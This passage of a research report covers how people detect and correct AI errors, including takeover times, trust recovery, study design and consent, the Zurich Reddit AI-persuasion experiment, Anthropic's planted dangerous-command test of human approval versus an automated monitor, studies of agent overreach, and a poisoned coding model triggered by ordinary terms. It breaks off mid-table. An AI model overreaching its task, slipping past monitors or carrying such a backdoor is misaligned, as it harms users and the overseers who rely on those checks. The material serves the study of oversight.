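The curve starts at 1 and falls with each correction. The usual way of estimating it, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts users who drop out for as long as testers could observe them. At each correction, it multiplies the curve by the share of users still under observation who have not corrected the error. For example, if one of ten users corrects the error after a minute, the curve falls to 0.9. If the recording then fails for two others, seven remain. When one of the seven corrects the error, the curve falls to 0.9 × 6/7, or about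 0.77.

The median correction time is the point at which the curve reaches one half. Design A has no median within the session, because 60% of its users still have the error at the end. The restricted mean always exists. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit, which equals the average correction time when everyone who takes longer than the limit counts as having taken exactly that long. With a limit of ten minutes:

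design A: (40 × 2 + 60 × 10) ÷ 100 = 6.8 minutes

design B: (70 × 3.5 + 30 × 10) ÷ 100 = 5.45 minutes

Over the ten minutes, the error went uncorrected for an average of 6.8 minutes in A and 5.45 minutes in B, so B did better.

The choice of limit can change which design does better. If every correction in A came at 2 minutes and every correction in B at 3.5, the two designs would tie at a limit of 5.5 minutes, and A would do better at a limit of 3 minutes. If the error is a wrong payment that becomes final after three minutes, A's users stop 40 payments and B's stop none. Testers should set the limit before they see the results, based on how long the damage can be reversed. If the curve covers only users who accepted the fault, its height at that deadline is the uncorrected share in the harm formula.

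Censoring also assumes that people who leave observation early would have corrected the error at the same rate as those who stay. This is usually true when a recording fails, but not when a participant hands in the work believing it is right. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, tasks lasted 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Treating the early finishers as censored would mean assuming that many of them were about to find the defect. It is more accurate to count them as not having corrected it up to the limit.

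### Takeover times in automated driving

Researchers studying automated driving have been taking measurements of this kind the longest. Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits. Takeover time runs from an alarm, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It includes the time the driver takes to notice the problem and begin to act, but not the time taken to correct it.

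*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time drivers took to resume control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, with an overall mean of 2.72. Much of the range comes from differences between situations, not between drivers. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Within studies that compared longer and shorter warnings, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with the longer warning. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds.

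Drivers also took control about a second faster the second time than the first. Testers who plant several errors in one session should expect a similar speed-up, so only the first error shows how long an unprepared user takes. Tiredness may have the opposite effect if people notice fewer faults late in a long session.

Even this large body of work has the same problem as designs A and B, because the original studies left out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the averages too low. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The size of some effects is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that an alarm shortened takeover by 0.58 seconds on average, about a fifth of the overall mean. *Systematic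 review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, gives a reduction of 64.7%.

In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little warning or a heavy mental load took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Short takeover times also tend to come from urgent situations, so a low average can be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should make sure drivers have enough time, not necessarily aim for a low average.

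The danger can continue after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 takeovers on real roads. They measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The driver had usually begun to respond, but time to collision kept falling while the braking took effect.

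Wang and Zhou therefore timed the end of the conflict separately. They counted it as resolved once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing in, for at least one second. Sensors sometimes lost the vehicle ahead before that happened, so they used the Kaplan–Meier method. Among the 2,031 cases, the estimated median was 2.1 seconds, and 75.5% of conflicts ended within five seconds. Wang and Zhou warn that these figures depend on the lost cases being like the others. The figures also cover only takeovers, so they don't measure how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

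Correcting an AI system too hastily can also do harm. A user who undoes an agent's last ten actions to remove one mistake may lose nine good ones. Testers should record whether a correction worked and what else it changed.

### Studies of language models and agents

Researchers use correction time much less than detection rates when they study people working with language models. Several 2026 studies measure something close to it, but none times users from the fault to the repair. The times in *Looks Fine to Me* cover whole tasks, including writing prompts, so they can't show whether the extra time helped participants find defects or was spent fixing them.

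*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) timed users recognising errors, but not correcting them. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web agent's answers were right after its runs had finished. They used either a standard record of the agent's steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the standard record.

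That comparison averages only successful users, as did the 2 and 3.5 minutes for designs A and B, but here the success rates don't reverse it. The published accuracy and confidence figures imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Spread over all 24, the saving of 41 seconds shrinks to about 22. With so few participants, the difference in speed could also be due to chance. The new display also had a drawback, because people who accepted a wrong answer with it rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, against 3.64 with the old display. If confident users are less likely to look again, a display that helps some users recognise errors sooner could delay correction for the rest. The study ended when participants gave their verdict, so it could not test this.

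Huq and colleagues logged 400 tasks and marked each step at which a person paused the agent, took over or handed control back. Their data show how far into a task people stepped in, but not how long after a mistake, because they did not mark when mistakes began. People also stepped in for other reasons, such as to add a preference they had forgotten to mention or to get past a CAPTCHA. The rate at which users interrupt a coding agent has the same two limitations.

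Combining such a log with the error markings of Duan and colleagues would give correction times in steps. Agents also correct many of their own errors, which complicates the measurement. The agents in their study, built on older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 54.8% of their errors in one set of computer tasks and 32.8% in a set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second, though the slowest took 78. At the 13 seconds a step that Huq and colleagues observed, a user would have less than half a minute to react before an agent that recovers in two steps.

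Agents sometimes correct their own errors before the user does, and a tester who credits these corrections to the user will overestimate the user's alertness. Treating them as censored is also doubtful, because the errors that agents fix quickly may be the ones that users notice most easily. The clearest solution is to report, over time, the shares of errors that the user corrected, that the agent corrected and that nobody corrected. A user who waits a few steps before interrupting is not necessarily inattentive, since the agent may fix the error itself.

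### Recovering trust after an error

Correcting an error and trusting the system again are separate events. Someone may fix a wrong figure in ten seconds and then avoid the assistant for a month. Someone who never notices the error has no reason to lose trust. Testers can measure recovery of trust by counting how many later answers a person sees before relying on the system as much as they did before the error. This measure is also subject to censoring, since some people never return to their earlier level of reliance.

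*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) studied recovery with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The confidence was a useful guide for most questions, but after the first ten, some groups saw a run of wrong answers given with high confidence before it became useful again.

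| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after them, up to question 40 | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five bad answers, people's judgement recovered almost to the level of the group that had seen none, but they kept betting about 1.5 cents less than that group. This caution lowered their earnings, which were about 4.0 cents a question afterwards in the main experiment, compared with 5.2 for the other group. A single bad answer had no clear effect on bets.

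Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants were betting on their own judgement, and could bet ten cents that the AI was wrong. A low bet may therefore reflect lost confidence in their ability to tell when the AI was right. The experiment shows slow recovery over 45 questions, but the average session lasted only 6.7 minutes, so it can't show how trust changes over days or weeks. Some lasting caution was also reasonable, because a third of the AI's first 15 answers had been confidently wrong. The right level of trust depends on how reliable the system is now, and trust before the error may have been too high.

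When an error occurs also matters. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a series of 14 images that an AI had supposedly checked for military threats or for content harmful to children. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 once, after the last image.

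Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. In the military setting, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with a series without errors. The difference in the social media setting was smaller and could have been due to chance. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the evidence that severity and timing reinforced each other also became weak.

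People may give most weight to what they saw last. Alternatively, those who saw the error early may have regained trust over the 13 correct results that followed, while those who saw it last had no such chance. A single rating at the end can't distinguish between these explanations. Testers would have to measure trust or reliance several times, and show as many correct outputs after a late error as after an early one.

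## Setting up a study: planted faults, sample size and consent

Testers can seldom fix a badly designed study after it ends, so they have to make most decisions before it starts. Suppose a company wants to know whether redesigning its coding agent's permission prompt would help users block dangerous commands more often.

### From the question to the debriefing

The company has to start by choosing a specific behaviour and a specific group of users. It could plant a command that deletes files outside the user's project, for example, whereas "dangerous commands" is too vague to test. If beginners are the most likely to approve such a command, testing it on the company's own engineers would reveal little about the risk.

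*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for one main outcome, which researchers register publicly before they collect data. It warns against studies that test, say, 12 outcomes in four subgroups. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of those 48 comparisons will look like real effects even if the AI changes nothing. The company might choose the share of users who block the planted command as its main outcome. It should also report how often users block harmless commands, to check whether they are just more cautious in general.

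Testers can plant the fault or wait for a natural one. Natural faults are realistic by definition, but they are slow to collect. Zhang found severe overstated success in around 2% of real programming sessions, so testers who wanted 600 cases would need about 30,000 sessions. They would also have to find the faults that users had missed. Planted faults appear on schedule, but testers may invent faults that no real agent would produce, so they should copy them from real failures where they can.

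Researchers then randomly assign participants to the prompts. The guidelines recommend measuring skill and experience with AI beforehand and randomising within each level, so that one group doesn't end up with most of the experts. Colleagues who talk to each other should be in the same group. The two versions should differ only in the feature under test, and participants who ignore the new prompt still count in the group that received it.

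The right comparison group depends on what the testers want to know:

| Comparison group | What the difference measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | Whether the AI leaves people better or worse off | Participants may use AI anyway |
| People using the same AI without the planted fault | What the fault does to their decisions | Unplanned faults may appear in both groups |
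| People using a different safeguard | Which safeguard works better | Both may be inadequate |

The company needs the last of these, with the old prompt as the other safeguard. It has become hard to keep a comparison group that works without AI. *Cyborg evals* cites a survey by the evaluation group METR in which 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The proposed solution is to compare people using current models with people using the next generation. That measures the improvement between generations, but not the effect of having AI at all.

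Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The interviewees run "human uplift studies", which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. They suggested using restricted laptops and blocked websites to keep comparison groups from using AI. They also suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty and testers can exclude their data.

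The session log should record which version of the model each participant used. One interviewee, while planning a cybersecurity study, noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. The log should also confirm that the fault appeared on the participant's screen. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of the people who read a text labelled as AI-generated recalled any mention of a source. The label hardly changed their ratings, but most of them may never have noticed it. Testers who plant a fault can ask participants afterwards what they saw.

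The session ends with a debriefing, in which the testers explain what they planted and why.

### Faults that are too common in the test

Planting ten faults per session instead of one would give the company ten times as many observations. It would probably also make users look more vigilant than they normally are, because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

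People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the standard demonstration, a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are also rare in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

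*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from other items did not measurably change, but their threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. That figure may be too high, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices, so recruiting experts won't prevent this shift.

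A hypothetical reviewer of AI answers with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 shows how large the distortion can be. With no bias, the reviewer detects 84% of wrong answers and rejects 16% of right ones. If wrong answers become rare and the reviewer's bias moves one unit towards acceptance, the reviewer detects 50% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, although sensitivity is still 2. A test in which half of the answers were wrong would overstate the detection rate by 34 percentage points.

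It is less certain how far this applies to AI users, because the experiments mostly used images. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and in some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Someone who approves a hundred commands and sees nothing go wrong gets some feedback, but someone who reads a chatbot's account of medieval history may never learn which parts were false.

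The safest design is one fault per person, late in a session of otherwise correct outputs. Practice rounds also need care. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the several ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. These bursts also increased false alarms, so a warm-up full of obvious mistakes could make participants more suspicious than ordinary users for the rest of the session.

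### Participants who don't behave like users

People who know they are being watched may read more carefully, and those who guess the purpose may look for the fault. Testers can tell participants that they are in a study without saying which behaviour it measures. Anthropic did this when it planted a dangerous permission prompt, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 13.6% of the paid participants blocked the command. Players of an online game that asks them to look for dangerous commands caught about two in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The game and the study differ in too many other ways for knowledge of the purpose to explain the whole gap. Testers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently.

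Low stakes may make participants less careful. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, so some may have approved a command that they would have refused on their own projects. Paying for good work can restore some of the stakes, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that incentives may change performance dramatically. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, extra rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. A bonus for blocking dangerous commands would also reveal the purpose of the study. Paying for finished, correct work is better, because participants then have to weigh the time they spend checking against the money they would lose by not checking.

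Paid testers may differ from real users in skill and motivation. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers can report how their sample differs from the users they care about and repeat the study with a smaller group of real users. If the two groups' detection rates are far apart, the paid testers' rate isn't the better estimate just because their sample is larger.

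Participants also know they are using an AI, and their expectations of it affect how they work. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw no complete solution to this problem. Researchers can at least hide from graders which group each participant was in. When a study is about reliance, these expectations are arguably part of what it should measure, since real users have them too.

### How many participants

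Suppose the old prompt leads 14% of users to block the dangerous command, close to Anthropic's figure, and the company hopes that the new one will raise this to 20%. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The result is:

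n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1600) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 610

The company needs about 610 people per group, or 1,220 in all. If it expected the new prompt to double detection to 28%, about 130 per group would be enough. For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which raises the number needed per group to about 1,040. To find out whether the new prompt helps beginners more than experts, the company would need roughly four times as many people as for the main comparison.

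Few studies are that large. The median sample in the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110. With 55 people in each group, the company would have about a 13% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20%. It could reliably detect an improvement only if the new prompt raised the rate to about 36%. A small study that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards are equally good.

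Showing each person several faults reduces the number of participants needed, but by less than it might seem, because a careless person tends to miss all of them. If each person sees m faults and the correlation between one person's responses is r, the number of observations has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five faults and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the company would need 1,098 observations per group instead of 610. At five observations each, that takes about 220 people per group, still far fewer than the 610 needed if each person saw one fault. However, showing each person more faults makes faults more common, and the first one may alert people to the rest.

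A different calculation applies when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 100 people use a system and none of them comes to harm. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3% the chance is still 4.8%, so the study can't confidently rule out a rate just below that. A convenient approximation is:

highest plausible rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of participants

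For a product with a million users, a 3% rate of harm would mean 30,000 people harmed. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, a study needs about 3,000 participants and no cases of harm among them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) disputes the need for numbers like these. After trial runs of a laboratory protocol, it argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators and designers rarely need a single yes or no. This is persuasive when a red team is looking for unknown problems. If five people approve a deletion because the file path runs off the edge of the screen, that is enough reason to fix the screen. But five people are too few to show that one prompt works better than another, which is what the company wants to claim.

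### Consent when the purpose has to stay hidden

Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves, including its risks, before they agree to take part. But a participant who knows in advance that the eleventh command will be dangerous is no longer useful to the study. Defenders of withholding such details argue that only natural reactions reveal the danger, and that the findings protect far more people than the study inconveniences. Critics reply that people can't agree to something they don't know about. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people who take part in research provide a service and are therefore entitled to know about even low risks.

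Most researchers use partial disclosure, in which participants agree to a kind of experience without being told when it will happen. Participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) read beforehand that information in the study might be inaccurate. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants were warned about contentious content and could stop at any time, but learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model.

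Such warnings may affect the result, because people who expect inaccurate information have a reason to check it. Researchers could estimate the effect by randomly assigning participants to receive either a specific warning or a vaguer one, as long as the vaguer one still covers the real risks.

Before a study starts, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reads the plan and decides whether the value of the results justifies the risks to participants. It may exempt a low-risk study from full review, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's committee did with the conspiracy experiments. Committees at Oxford and MIT and a board at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the research in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Companies that test their own products may not need formal approval, but Waters, in *Human Subjects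 Research*, recommends that they use the methods of human-subjects research anyway.

Committees usually accept a study more readily if the harm in it is not real. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did nothing dangerous. Testers can also give an agent a disposable copy of a database, or ask a pharmacist to approve a prescription for an invented patient. But each substitute lowers the stakes, which makes the behaviour a little less natural.

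Debriefing has to correct any false beliefs the study created, so testers should also supply the right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned afterwards whether a person or an AI had been persuading them, and saw the correct answers to the quiz questions. Testers should let people withdraw their data, and should send the debriefing to anyone who left early, because someone who quits a medical study halfway through may otherwise go home believing in a wrong dose.

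### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit users without their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than a thousand such comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended.

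Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that users of the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They apologised for breaking the rules, but considered the subject important enough to justify it. iAfrica reported that their draft findings put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The draft also noted that users never raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments. It would be hard to learn this from people who were expecting an AI, although some users may have had suspicions they did not voice.

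Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers had falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on unsuspecting people. That method avoids the deception, but researchers can't use it to learn whether people in a live discussion would recognise an AI.

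Others objected on behalf of the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether its users would still trust that they were talking to people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, argues that rules based on individual consent can overlook harm to a community. Asking the moderators first would have partly addressed these concerns. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

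Ethics review did not prevent this. According to Ho (2025), a university committee had reviewed the project the year before and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and that its recommendations were not legally binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

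Later work weakens the claim that such research has to be secret. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) consented at the start to possible exposure to persuasive information, and an automatic system immediately alerted the researchers to unsafe exchanges. People who have consented may be more guarded than strangers on a forum, so this design doesn't fully replace the Zurich design, but the participants' consent seems worth the loss of realism. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, likewise condemn the Zurich experiment without rejecting experiments on online platforms.

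### Harms that testers cannot try on people

Consent and debriefing can't justify every study. Testers can't let a chatbot encourage suicide to see whether a suicidal person resists, or give a patient a wrong dose to see whether the patient swallows it, because a debriefing would come too late. They also can't hand out working instructions for a biological weapon and count how many people succeed, because the danger extends to people who never consented.

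The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed could not recruit real attackers, so they used students or professionals, whose skills and motives differ. Their studies of dangerous biology or hacking can measure whether AI helps these participants with a safer task. Poor results on one task don't rule out success by another method.

Experiments can't study very rare harms because they would need too many participants. Ruling out a harm that affects more than one user in a million would take about three million participants, with none of them harmed. For all these cases, testers have to measure how often the model produces the dangerous behaviour, use simulated users, or study records of past harm.

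## Experiments with planted errors and dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an experiment that planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions. A research vendor recruited paid testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused the command in 143 sessions, a detection rate of 13.6%.

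Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. A week after publishing these figures, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans, so the company had a commercial interest in the comparison.

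### What human review adds to the automated check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%. They would have missed 110, compared with 116 for the check alone and 910 for the tester alone.

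A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught 6, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because their danger was harder to see.

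The benefit also depends on whether users can overrule the check. If they could, and responded as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands it had blocked. A warning that the check had blocked a command would probably make them more careful, but the experiment did not test this. In practice, auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so users make the decisions in the sessions that have looked most dangerous.

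The published results don't include how often testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code users in general reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, which is low but better than clicking without reading. The check can't have reached 89% by blocking nearly everything, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work.

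### Why people approve dangerous commands

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. The obvious explanation is habituation, where people who have seen dozens of harmless prompts approve the next one without reading it. Players of the online game run by scalex.dev also missed more threats towards the end of a session, but the game was timed and they may have rushed.

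The decline is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late, or whether its position was random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. If they had kept catching commands at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Some testers may have formed the habit earlier, in their own work.

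Researchers have proposed other reasons why users approve dangerous commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) partly blames the prompts, which show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains. If this is right, users could read the prompt carefully and still miss the danger.

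The game partly supports both explanations. Its players, who were looking for threats, missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. The players may have been more expert, but the size of the gap suggests that many testers could have recognised the danger if they had looked for it. Players did much worse when a familiar script name hid the threat, even though the history just above the prompt showed what the script contained. They missed 52.5% of these threats, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

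Better prompts can help with dangers that are hard to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless alone but break the user's instructions when combined with earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

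Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
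| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

Sensitivity, calculated from the pooled approval rates, rises at each step, which means reviewers got better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, though they also became somewhat more cautious in general. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The last step only reorganised that information, and its estimated effect after adjustment was to reduce unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two prompts.

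Careful review also takes time. The best prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the shortest one, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts. Someone who gets that many prompts a day has an understandable reason to skim, even if each extra check is worth the time to protect the files.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that showing fewer prompts did not solve the problem. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action, and another had an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

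The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than those who judged every action, by 20.1 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the three designs differed in too many ways to establish the cause. An average of 18 prompts is also too few to test for fatigue that might set in after 50.

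### How far the 13.6% applies

The detection rate was about 45% with Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt, and Yan's figures imply a rate of about 60% for people who judged every action. Bad actions were much more common in both studies than in Anthropic's experiment, and this difference by itself tends to raise detection.

Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code. The low stakes may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, so the net effect is unclear. Unlike a real user who asks an agent to tidy a project, they also didn't know which files mattered or what the request was meant to cover. They had only the command itself to go on, and the automated check could read that too.

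This is a serious limitation, because the check is weakest where the user's intention matters. Anthropic tested the earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped instructions from Anthropic employees, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action. Human review might therefore add more in such cases than it did in the experiment, where it added 6 catches. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

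Yan's results support this, implying that the automated reviewer blocked about 54% of overreaching actions, slightly fewer than the people who judged every action. Yan did not test Anthropic's check, so the results don't contradict the 89%, but they show that an automated reviewer doesn't always beat people by a wide margin when the danger depends on what the user asked for.

Each session in the Anthropic study contained only one fault, so nobody can tell whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or whether most people are careful about one time in seven. In the first case, an employer could choose better reviewers, but in the second, choosing different people would change little, and two independent reviewers would together catch only about 25% of the commands.

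The software developer Simon Willison, writing the day after publication, accepted that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but objected that the check would still let through 11% of the harmful actions. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims, especially about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This would also protect users from the 110 commands that both the testers and the check missed.

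### Insecure code that works

The danger of a deletion command is at least partly visible in the prompt. Insecure code is harder to catch because it can do everything the programmer asked for and pass every test while still leaving an opening for an attacker.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model for a coding assistant on insecure examples, so that it would suggest insecure code when a programmer's request contained certain ordinary programming terms. An attacker could do something similar by publishing insecure code where AI developers collect training data.

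Thirty professional developers, including 12 who worked mainly in security, each did three programming tasks. Ten used a code generator, which writes whole passages from a description; ten used a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of a line; and ten had no AI tool. The table shows the share of developers in each group whose code contained each weakness.

| Weakness | No tool | Completion | Generation |
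|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Weak encryption method | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Database open to hostile input | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System commands open to hostile input | 20% | 50% | 70% |

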